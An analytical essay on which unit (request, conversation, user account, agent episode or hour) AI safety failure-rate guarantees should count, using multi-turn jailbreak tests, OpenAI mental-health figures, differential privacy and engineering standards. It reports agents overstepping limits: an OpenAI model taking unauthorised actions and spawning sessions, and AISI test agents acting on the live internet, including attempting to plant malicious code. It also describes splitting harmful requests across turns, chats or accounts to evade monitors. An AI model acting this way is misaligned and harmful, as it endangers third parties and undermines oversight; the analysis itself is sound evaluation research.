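Each interval applies to conversations generated by one rule about one harmful goal. It doesn't estimate how often the public receives harmful answers. Wang and colleagues want the links to capture realistic conversational flow, but language models wrote the queries and a fixed rule picks from them. Their data don't measure what share of real conversations resemble these. If the share were one in 100,000 and 72% of those conversations failed, they would add about seven failures per million conversations.

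The upper bounds don't limit what a determined attacker could achieve either, because the adaptive rule chooses from 100 queries written in advance and reacts only to whether the model refused. A person can read a partial answer and write a new message to get the rest. The upper bound of 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 applies only to this simulated attacker, and a skilled human might exceed it.

C3LLM counts conversations, but its judge, as the paper defines it, checks whether an individual response reveals the harmful goal. If a model gives one third of the dangerous instructions in each of three responses, the conversation could pass. The method could therefore miss risks that accumulate over several responses, which are the best argument for using the whole conversation as the unit. A judge that read the whole transcript before giving its verdict would fix this problem without changing the statistics.

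Wang and colleagues argue that single-turn tests seriously underestimate risk. They sent each of the 100 queries to the models without history and compared the share of harmful responses with the certified lower bounds for conversations. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the lower bound exceeded the single-query share by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 combinations of goal and rule. But a conversation gives the model five chances to fail instead of one. If every query failed 20% of the time regardless of history, 67% of five-query conversations would fail. When they used fixed five-query conversations as the baseline instead, the lower bound was higher in only 22 of the 160 combinations. They acknowledge that neither baseline is directly comparable.

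Their test of conversation length has the same weakness. For one randomly chosen goal, longer conversations raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, but this could be due to either the influence of earlier turns or the extra chances to fail. The bounds for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral barely changed, and Mistral was already failing very often in short conversations.

The individual cases are better evidence that the conversation history itself matters. Models that refused a harmful query on its own sometimes answered it when the conversation also contained other questions, even loosely related ones. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave only general information about chemicals unless earlier turns had made clear which toxin the user meant. These examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

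### The same test as a Lumos program

Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the graph-path test in Lumos, their programming language for describing prompt distributions. For each three-turn conversation, the program picks a query from the graph, then one linked to it, then one linked to the second, skipping any query it has already used. Each new request contains the whole conversation so far. At the end, the program records one yes or no for the conversation, and it records yes only if the judge finds all three responses safe.

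The tester chooses the number of conversations and the confidence level. Other Lumos programs in the paper, for bias and medical questions, use 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. If a tester ran the three-turn program on 1,000 conversations and found no failures, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.4%, compared with 7.1% for 50 conversations.

The two versions sample slightly different distributions. The original picks the last query first and works backwards, while the Lumos program starts from the first query. If all choices are equally weighted, every query in the pool is equally likely to come last in the original's plain version, but in Lumos queries with many links are more likely to come last. Publishing the sampling rule along with the result lets readers spot such differences.

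Chaudhary and colleagues also explain that independence requires every conversation to start from the same state and the judge to open a new session each time, with no stored answers. The judge's behaviour must also stay the same throughout the test. If the judge is a commercial model, the provider could break this condition by updating the model halfway through without the tester knowing.

### Simulated users, varying lengths and new chats

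The main objection to certifying conversations is that the tester has to invent them. Logged conversations can't be used instead, because their users were responding to an earlier model, so the tester has to simulate the user. C3LLM uses a random process with prewritten queries, while Laban and colleagues use another language model.

A simulated user can do its job accurately without being realistic. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their simulated conversations by hand and found errors by the simulator or the automatic scoring in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. They still say the conversations don't represent those between people and AI. They argue that performance probably drops further in real use, because their simulated user always supplies enough information to solve the task and rarely goes off topic. They may be right,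 but the drop could also be smaller, because real users often give most of the details in their first message and could help the model recover by pointing out a mistake, whereas the simulated user only reveals the next shard.

Measuring real traffic requires no simulator but makes failures harder to count. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses in production by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that finding a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on what counted as a failure only 71% to 77% of the time.

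Designers of single-request tests must also choose a distribution, so the objection applies to both units. It is more serious for conversations because the distribution must also include a rule for what the user does after every possible reply. But a tester can publish that rule, as C3LLM and Lumos do, and the guarantee then holds for that rule.

Conversations also vary in length. Real ones can have one turn or several hundred, but C3LLM tests conversations of five turns and the Lumos program tests three. A certificate for five turns places no limit on the failure rate at fifty. Sampling conversations of every length gives an average failure rate that depends on the mix of lengths. Suppose 1% of short conversations fail and 10% of long ones do. If 5% of conversations are long, the overall rate is 1.45%. If users come to rely on the system more and 20% become long, the rate rises to 2.8%,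 even though the model hasn't changed. Reporting a separate rate for each range of lengths would avoid this, but the tester would need enough conversations in each range.

The operator can also change the rate by redefining where a conversation ends. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations contain one bad response each, a failure rate of 4%. If the operator's software starts a new conversation halfway through each one, the same responses give 40 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 2%. The shorter history might also make the model safer, but the rate would halve even if the model's responses stayed the same.

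A user who gets a refusal can also open a new chat and try again. The new request won't include the messages that made the model cautious unless the service carries information over from earlier chats. C3LLM's simulated attacker has only one conversation, so it can't do this. OpenAI describes a subtler case, in which one conversation contains signs of harmful intent and a later one contains a request that looks harmless by itself. A judge who reads each conversation separately could reasonably pass both.

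## The user account as the unit

Harm can build up over months of chatbot use even if no single conversation goes badly wrong. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort every night may gradually stop seeing friends, even though each night's replies are kind and sensible. A user can also collect the parts of something dangerous over many chats. In both cases the harm is done to or by a person, and an account is the closest thing to a person that an operator can count. A parent or regulator can also use a failure rate per account to see how many users the system fails in a month, which a rate per request can't show by itself.

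Accounts are much harder to test than conversations. A tester can open a thousand fresh chats in an afternoon but can't easily simulate months of use by a thousand people. Neither C3LLM nor Lumos attempts this. Most of the evidence about accounts therefore comes from operators, who hold the logs.

### The same signs, per user and per message

In its October 2025 announcement on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of mental health problem. It gave each estimate both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

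| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are higher because one worrying message can be enough to count a user, while that user's ordinary messages lower the message rate. The two columns can also be used to estimate how concentrated these messages are among a few users, but the estimate depends on how many messages people send, which the announcement doesn't give. Suppose the average is 25 a week. If the messages with signs of psychosis or mania came from users at random, about 0.25% of users would send at least one. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so each of these users would have to send three or four such messages on average. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives five.

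The Decoder's news report *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people. Based on roughly 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 could show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.2 million could show signs in each of the other two categories. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

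These figures count users who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT responds well to them. To estimate how many users ChatGPT failed, OpenAI would also need the share of these people who received a bad response. Its announcement reports that the updated model complied with OpenAI's policies in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations for their difficulty, as it did its long ones, so the remaining 8% can't be used to estimate how many of the 560,000 people ChatGPT fails each week.

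OpenAI also defined the signs of suicide risk differently for users and for messages. The 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, which is a much broader category. Under the broader definition, the share of users would be at least as high and probably higher, so the clustering calculation is meaningless for this row.

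The length of the period also matters. If the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, 0.07% a week is also 0.07% a year. If different people do each week, the yearly figure is 3.6%. A guarantee about accounts therefore has to state its period, just as a guarantee about conversations has to state their length.

### Carrying safety information between conversations

OpenAI addresses risks that emerge across separate conversations with *safety summaries*, which it described in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. So far they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The company may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

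OpenAI tested the system on simulated high-risk cases that spanned several conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but by the same reasoning as for its long single conversations, the earlier system must have failed at least a third of the harm-to-others tests.

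OpenAI also had the notes rated in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because a mistaken note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations that raise no concerns of their own. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

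Safety summaries also weaken the statistical case for counting conversations. Two conversations with the same user are no longer independent if a note from the first can change the replies in the second. A test that starts every conversation from a clean state, as C3LLM and Lumos do, measures how the system treats people with no history, which may differ from how it treats the people at greatest risk.

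Without such notes, a new chat can give a user a fresh start. In *The Violation State* (2026), a small study of ChatGPT, researchers triggered copyright violations in 30 separate sessions and found that each new session began with the same safety behaviour as the last. They infer that ChatGPT's safeguards worked within sessions and did not build up a record on the account, but allow that account-level checks might work over longer periods than their experiment. Copyright violation is a mild offence, so the result is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to repeated requests for help with violence.

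### Harm divided over many requests

A user can split a harmful task into requests that an honest user might also make. A per-request guarantee can then be true even though that user gets what the provider meant to withhold.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replace the yes-or-no judgement with a measure of how much the answers teach the person. Suppose someone wants the answer to a forbidden question and gives the correct answer probability p before using the model and q afterwards. The leakage is

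q × log(q/p).

Without the factor q, a rise from 10% to 90% would count the same as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, because the ratio is the same. With q and natural logarithms, the first has a leakage of 1.98 and the second 0.02, which matches the intuition that a person whose probability is still below 1% has learned little of use.

Glukhov and colleagues then ask what happens over k queries. Suppose a safeguard limits the expected leakage from any single query to b, whatever the person asks and already believes. They prove that the total satisfies

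total leakage ≤ k × b + a dependence term.

The dependence term measures how much each answer is related to the earlier ones, given what the person believed at the start. If the model's answers are deterministic, or independent given those beliefs, the term is zero and the limit is k times b. The theorem takes the set of queries as given, but a real person usually chooses the next question after reading the last answer.

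To limit what one person can learn in total, a provider has to divide that limit by the number of queries the person may make. If the total is 1 and the person may ask 100 questions, the limit per query, b, is 0.01. One safeguard in the paper returns the model's real answer with some probability and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider can return real answers only 2% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions also get the safe string 98% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a real answer can become very low, and they prove that any safeguard of this kind also limits what honest users can learn.

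The recipe also requires the largest leakage that any single answer could cause, across every possible question and every starting belief the provider wants to cover. It is hard to see how a provider could calculate this for a general-purpose model. For choosing a unit, the theorem is useful mainly because it shows that k must include all of a person's queries. If the provider counts only the queries in one conversation, opening a new conversation resets the count, and the guarantee no longer covers the person's total leakage.

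Later work has mostly tried to detect divided misuse instead of bounding it. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests a monitor that keeps the most suspicious prompts from each user's whole history and judges them together. The monitor detected misuse better than judging prompts separately did, but it assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to that person, even across sessions.

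*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies misuse spread over several accounts. A standard monitor, which scores one agent transcript at a time, caught this misuse only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. The paper's monitor pools weak evidence from related transcripts, whichever account they came from. In simulated traffic it caught the attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large service has far more harmless traffic than any simulation. These results are detection rates for particular simulated attacks, so they don't put an upper limit on the failure rate per account the way a guarantee would.

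### Differential privacy already states its unit

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem to one that privacy researchers faced earlier. Organisations used to protect people in published data by removing names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could identify individuals. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical framework developed in response, limits how much a published statistic or a trained model can reveal about any one unit of the underlying data, usually by adding random noise.

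The definition compares two *neighbouring* datasets, X and X′, which are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit. A randomised algorithm A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(X) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(X′) is in S] + δ.

Here ε limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Both letters mean something different in a failure guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one unit can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

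Near and Darais (2023) argue that what a privacy guarantee counts as one unit in many ways matters more to people's privacy than the size of ε. They make the argument in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, which has since published a final version. Their example is a coffee shop that publishes how many pumpkin spice lattes it sold in a month, when one customer bought 610 of the 632. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee hides whether she bought one latte more or fewer, but not whether she bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is a customer, it hides her whole purchase history. Similarly, a guarantee for each taxi trip protects a single journey, but the published data can still reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais recommend the user as the default unit and warn that guarantees with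 different units aren't directly comparable.

A guarantee per record does imply something about a person with k records, but the protection weakens quickly. Suppose δ is zero. Removing the person's first record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing the second changes it by at most the same factor again, and so on. After all k records are gone, the factors multiply to e^(kε), so a guarantee of ε per record becomes one of k × ε for the person. When δ isn't zero, it grows too, to

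δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)),

because each later allowance passes through all the factors before it.

In real data, k varies enormously. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used emails from the energy company Enron and treated each sender as a person. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, the average was 13.2 and the most prolific had 5,049. With ε = 0.1 per email, the simple formula k × ε gives the median sender 0.2, which is still strong protection, and the most prolific sender about 505, which is no protection. Tighter formulas for the standard method of private training show that the true protection is somewhat better, but people who contribute more still get less protection.

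Chua and colleagues study two ways to protect everyone equally. One keeps at most k records per person and adds enough noise to protect a group of k records. The other samples people instead of records at each training step, averages each person's influence on the model, caps the size of that average and adds noise. Both make the model less accurate. When they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on at most ten emails per sender, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) was 19.5 without privacy noise. The first method raised it to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

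*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee for Google's one-billion-parameter language model of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence of 1,024 training tokens. The team's software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. It can also sample one document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the repeats as separate units. If a document fills one sequence and appears seven times, the simple formula for combining the repeats gives ε = 14 and δ of about 0.00002 for the document. The document could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 1.2 million, compared with about 7 for a single sequence.

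The guarantee makes this limit clear by stating its unit. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that the model can generally supply a fact that appears in many training sequences. They say that protection per user would be better wherever there is a clear link between data and users. Much of VaultGemma's training text comes from web documents, where such a link is often missing. The team tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50, even approximately.

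*We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that real deployments of differential privacy often don't fully disclose their guarantees. Apple does state a unit, but its guarantees are per data collection event. Because its devices send a limited number of events each day, the blog *Ted is writing things* converts these guarantees to a unit of one user on one day. For the iPhone and Mac features listed there, ε then ranges from 2 for statistics on health data types to 16 for statistics on videos that play automatically.

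An average-case AI failure rate can't be converted from requests to people as safely as a privacy guarantee can. Differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, so multiplying the per-record bound by the number of records a person contributed gives a valid bound for that person. An average-case failure rate holds only for requests drawn at random from the reference distribution. Suppose the average rate is 0.01% and a user in crisis sends 100 requests. Multiplying gives at most a 1% chance of any failure. But if the model fails on 1% of requests like hers, she should expect one failure on average. An every-history bound can be multiplied by 100 to give a valid limit for anyone who sends 100 requests.

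### Accounts that aren't people

All of this assumes that each account represents one person. O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, from a book on differential privacy, warns that the units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals, which makes the guarantee harder to interpret. AI accounts have this problem because one person may have several accounts and several people may share one.

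One person may hold several accounts, and someone whose account is blocked can open another, so the monitor that follows a user's history is weaker in practice than in a test. Extra accounts can also lower the measured failure rate, just as splitting conversations in two does. Pooling evidence across accounts, as Brown and colleagues do, helps catch coordinated misuse, but it doesn't show the operator how many people are behind the accounts, so it can't correct the failure rate.

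A business account may serve thousands of people. Suppose a shop's chatbot has 10,000 customers a month, and each has a 0.01% chance of getting a bad response. If one bad response counts as a failure for the whole account, the account fails in 63% of months, although almost every customer is fine. A guarantee that mixes this account with personal accounts would be hard to interpret. The provider could count the shop's customers instead, but only if the shop passed on an identifier for each one. Otherwise, the provider might not be able to tell one customer who gets ten bad responses from ten customers who get one each.

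The more serious objection is about privacy, because an operator that counts failures per person has to link what each person says across conversations. *The Violation State* argues that keeping sessions separate protects users' privacy and prevents one mistaken flag from following them permanently, although it also makes systematic misuse harder to notice. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a misuse monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In its tests, monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway. In a real service, some of those users would have their work interrupted or their messages sent to a human reviewer, even though no harm would have followed.

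Because dangerous accounts are rare, most of the accounts a monitor flags may be harmless. Suppose one account in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous accounts but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million accounts, it flags 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about a hundred innocent people for every dangerous account they found.

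Operators can reduce the loss of privacy by linking conversations for a shorter time. OpenAI's user figures cover one week, and its safety summaries expire. But the shorter the period, the less an account-level guarantee covers slow harms, which are the main reason to want one. Near and Darais describe the same trade-off in differential privacy, where a limit on each person's data per month protects what someone does in one month but not what they do every month. An operator that links no conversations also can't tell how many different people its failures came from.

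## The agent episode as the unit

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut the cost of its online storage. The agent lists the stored files, finds that old backups take up most of the space, and shortens how long the system keeps them, a setting it has permission to change. That night the automatic clean-up deletes the only copy of last year's accounts. Someone checking each of the agent's actions separately could reasonably approve them all, even though nobody at the company would have approved the result.

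OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the strongest case for counting whole episodes, based on failures of this kind. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods took actions that OpenAI had not authorised and that its existing tests had not caught, so the company paused access until it had new tests and safeguards. Many controls on AI assistants check actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI argues that this isn't enough when an agent works for hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It concludes that tests should match both the distribution and the length of runs in real use.

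The sum of the steps' failure rates is a valid upper bound on the episode's failure rate only if every failed episode contains at least one failed step. In the storage example no step fails, so a failure rate of zero per step is compatible with any failure rate per episode. An every-history bound doesn't help either, because it limits the probability of a response that the judge would flag, and the judge flags none of these steps.

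As with conversations, though, a judge who had read the whole run and knew the backups were the only copies could flag the setting change as a failed step. OpenAI's new monitor works this way, and can pause the session and alert the user. Part of OpenAI's argument is therefore about what the judge sees, and a tester could accept that part and still count steps.

A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to do something unwanted, and the later steps may differ from the early ones. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. A test made of short runs can't reveal this kind of problem, however many steps the runs contain in total.

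OpenAI's own results are encouraging but don't amount to a guarantee. It built its new tests from failures it had seen. That is a sensible way to check whether a repair works, but, like its hand-picked mental health conversations, the tests don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier, but it doesn't state how many runs that covers, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on the rate of such attempts.

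### Success once and success every time

A tester who counts episodes needs a rule for what makes one a success. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, end an episode when the agent declares that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps. In most cases a program then scores the files the agent has left behind. They use two measures of reliability:

- *pass@1* is the probability that a single run succeeds.
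- *passᵏ* is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed.

If an agent completes a task with probability p each time and every run starts clean, passᵏ for that task is pᵏ. The formula doesn't hold for averages across tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, on which GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass⁸ of 25% on retail tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance, the agent would complete only 1.9% of them eight times in a row. The real figure is much higher because some tasks are easier for the agent than others. An agent that always completed a quarter of the tasks, and completed each of the others 48% of the time, would produce both published numbers.

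A guarantee has to specify whether each run gets a new task. An office that uses an agent for the same payroll job every night needs passᵏ for that job, the chance that k runs of it all succeed. If a provider's customers all brought different tasks, and those tasks resembled the ones in τ-bench, the chance that eight runs in a row succeed would be 1.9%, compared with 25% for eight runs of the same task.

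If a run counted as a success when the agent did nothing unsafe, the all-of-k measure would give the chance that all k runs were safe. Suppose 99.9% of runs are safe and a firm starts 1,000 independent runs a month, each on a new task. The chance of a month without an unsafe run is 37%. Jones and colleagues forecast the same kind of aggregate risk for requests.

Khanal and colleagues measured how success changes with the length of the task. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two setups, which produced 23,392 completed episodes. One setup was a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, and the other added a notepad that the model could write to and reread at every step. Every episode started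 with a fresh copy of the task's files. The table gives pass@1 in the plain loop.

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if each step failed independently, which bears on whether per-step failure rates multiply. For the choice of unit, the changes in ranking matter more. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but Llama was 20 percentage points ahead on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air scored best on short tasks and came fourth on the longest. A buyer who compared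 these models on short episodes could easily pick the wrong one for long work, which supports OpenAI's advice to match episode length.

However, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. This probably explains why the models' average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The runs were also short compared with those that worry OpenAI. The paper gives the limit as 50 steps in one place and 70 in another.

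These rates measure task completion, so they can't stand in for rates of harm. The scoring program checks only the result, so it would pass an agent that wrote a perfect summary but emailed a confidential file to a stranger along the way, and fail one that gave up after two harmless steps. A safety guarantee about episodes needs a judge who reads the whole run, including steps that left no trace in the final files.

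### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a count that shows how much the figure can depend on the unit. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents built on seven models worked on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer rejected. AISI has found no real-world harm as a result.

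Ten of the 122 runs failed, a rate of 8.2%. There were 19 actions, or 0.16 per run, but this is not a failure rate because one run can contain several actions. The 19 actions could have occurred in as few as one run or as many as 19, so the action count alone is consistent with a failure rate per run between 0.8% and 15.6%.

AISI also gives counts for each of the two models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine failed runs must have been Mythos 5's.

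| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions | Failure rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% |

The overall 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it isn't the rate for any one of them. More runs of Mythos 5 would have raised it. The zero in the third row doesn't show that the other five models are safe, because zero in 44 runs is consistent with a rate as high as about 6.6% for that mix of models.

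Calculating a rate per action would require the total number of actions the agents took in all 122 runs, which the *Incident Report* doesn't give. It would also require using the same definition of an action for the total and the failures. The 19 failures are closer to episodes of misbehaviour than to single tool calls, and AISI calls them "cases" as well as actions. OpenAI describes one of the two that involved its model as a series of separate steps.

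Suppose the runs averaged 500 tool calls, for a total of 61,000. If each of the 19 actions took one tool call, the failure rate per call would be 0.03%. If each took 20, it would be 0.6%. Both rates are far lower than the rate per run, since an agent went out of bounds in one run in twelve. An operator who saw only the 0.03% figure might well decide that the agents needed no extra supervision.

Choosing a unit is not enough to turn the 8.2% into a guarantee. For 10 failures in 122 runs, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper bound of 13.5% at 95% confidence, but it assumes the runs were independent. They weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. AISI adds that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

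The reference distribution was also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, although some agents broke rules even when they had what they needed. AISI doesn't claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. A per-episode rate from these runs applies to agents with these tasks and permissions, which ordinary customers don't have.

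### Runs of unequal length

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of the most serious case from AISI's technical report, and it spans 34.5 hours. In the 8.2%, a run of that length counts the same as one that ended after twenty minutes. Agent runs vary more in length than conversations do, and some have no natural end, such as when an agent watches an inbox all year.

Engineers who build safety equipment for factories and railways have long had rules for what to count. Their main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery. If a safety function is seldom needed, the standard uses the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed often or must work continuously, the standard uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

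Lundteigen and Rausand explain the reason in their lecture slides *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. An emergency shutdown system may be broken for months without harming anyone, so the important measure is the probability that it is broken when it is needed. A railway signalling system is in constant use, and any dangerous failure may lead directly to an accident, so the important measure is how often it fails. The standard separates the two cases at one demand a year.

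The first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), also limits what anyone may claim for a single system. The lowest failure probability allowed is 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a system in frequent or constant use. Intertek (2026), a certification company, lists the bands in the 2010 edition, which run from level 1 to level 4. Level 3 covers 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand, or 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. At every level the figure per demand is 10,000 times the figure per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the two scales roughly agree for a function needed once a year, which is where the standard switches between them. Lundteigen and Rausand still question why the line falls there, and note that the measure per demand also works for part of the high-demand range.

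A short agent task resembles a demand because someone starts it, it succeeds or fails, and it ends, so a failure rate per episode suits it. The agent that watches an inbox resembles the railway signal and needs a rate per hour. Many agent runs fall between the two. For a fire pump, which is a similar case, Lundteigen and Rausand suggest using both the probability that the pump fails to start when needed and the probability that it keeps running for a specified time. A run that may last 34 hours likewise needs both a probability and a stated duration.

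The tester can supply that duration by fixing a horizon, for example 200 steps, and recording whether each episode fails within it. An episode that finishes safely after 30 steps counts as a success. The standard calculation then works unchanged, without assuming anything about whether later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones. However, the guarantee covers only the first 200 steps, so it applies to the agent in use only if the product also stops there.

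An interrupted episode is a problem for this method because its outcome at step 200 is unknown, and counting it as safe makes the agent look safer than it is. AISI shut down all its evaluation runs within an hour of the security alert. Any runs still going had less time to misbehave, so the 8.2% may be too low for runs that continue to the end.

A rate per hour handles interruptions more easily. The tester adds up the hours that all the runs lasted, whether or not they finished, and divides the number of failures by the total. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

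1 − e^(−λt).

With λ at one failure per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% for a run of one hour, 3.4% for 34.5 hours and 29% for two weeks. One number covers runs of every length only if the rate is constant. The guidance in IEC 61508 on proving reliability by testing makes this an explicit condition, requiring the probability of having had no failure to shrink by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time (IEC, 2000). OpenAI found that its models forget instructions in long runs, which is a reason to doubt that agents meet the condition. A tester can check by working out the rate separately for the first hour, the second hour and so on, if enough runs last that long.

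The same guidance applies the rule of three to both kinds of rate. To show at 95% confidence that a system reaches level 3, its maker needs 30,000 demands or 300 million hours without a failure. A single machine would take about 34,000 years to run that many hours. IEC allows makers to add up the hours from several sites if the software version is identical and the pattern of use is similar. Agents are easy to copy, and 100,000 running side by side would reach the total in about four months. The developer would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and the copies would have to be independent.

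Failures per hour is also a less stable measure for software than for a pump. If a developer makes a model twice as fast, the agent takes twice as many steps in an hour, and its failure rate per hour doubles even if each step is as safe as before. A rate per step avoids this, but steps differ in size, since one tool call may read a file and another may run a program that changes thousands. Whichever measure the tester picks, the guarantee has to define it precisely enough for someone else to count the same way.

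### Where an episode ends

All these calculations assume the tester can tell where one episode stops and another starts. This was easy in Khanal and colleagues' experiment because each agent worked alone in its own copy of the files. It is harder with newer agents, which start other agents, keep notes for later and sometimes find each other.

OpenAI's post mentions a model that opened another agent session from inside its own. If the tester counts that session as a separate episode, the first can appear safe even though it led to a failure in the second. Counting the sessions separately also lowers the failure rate. Suppose 100 users each give an agent one task, every agent starts nine helpers, and one helper does something unsafe in five of the tasks. That is 5 failures in 1,000 sessions, or 0.5%, but 5% of the users had a task go wrong. Counting everything that follows from one user's instruction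 as a single episode gives the 5% figure and prevents an operator from lowering the rate by splitting the work among more helpers.

Dividing a long task among successive agents has a similar effect. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each, and they estimate that this could lift DeepSeek V3 from its 79.8% on the longest tasks towards the 92.9% it achieves on the shortest. But 92.9% is the success rate for each piece. If a long task has four independent pieces that must all succeed, the whole task succeeds only 74.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% before. The rate per episode improves while the user gets finished work less often. Splitting would help if something checked each piece and repeated the ones that failed.

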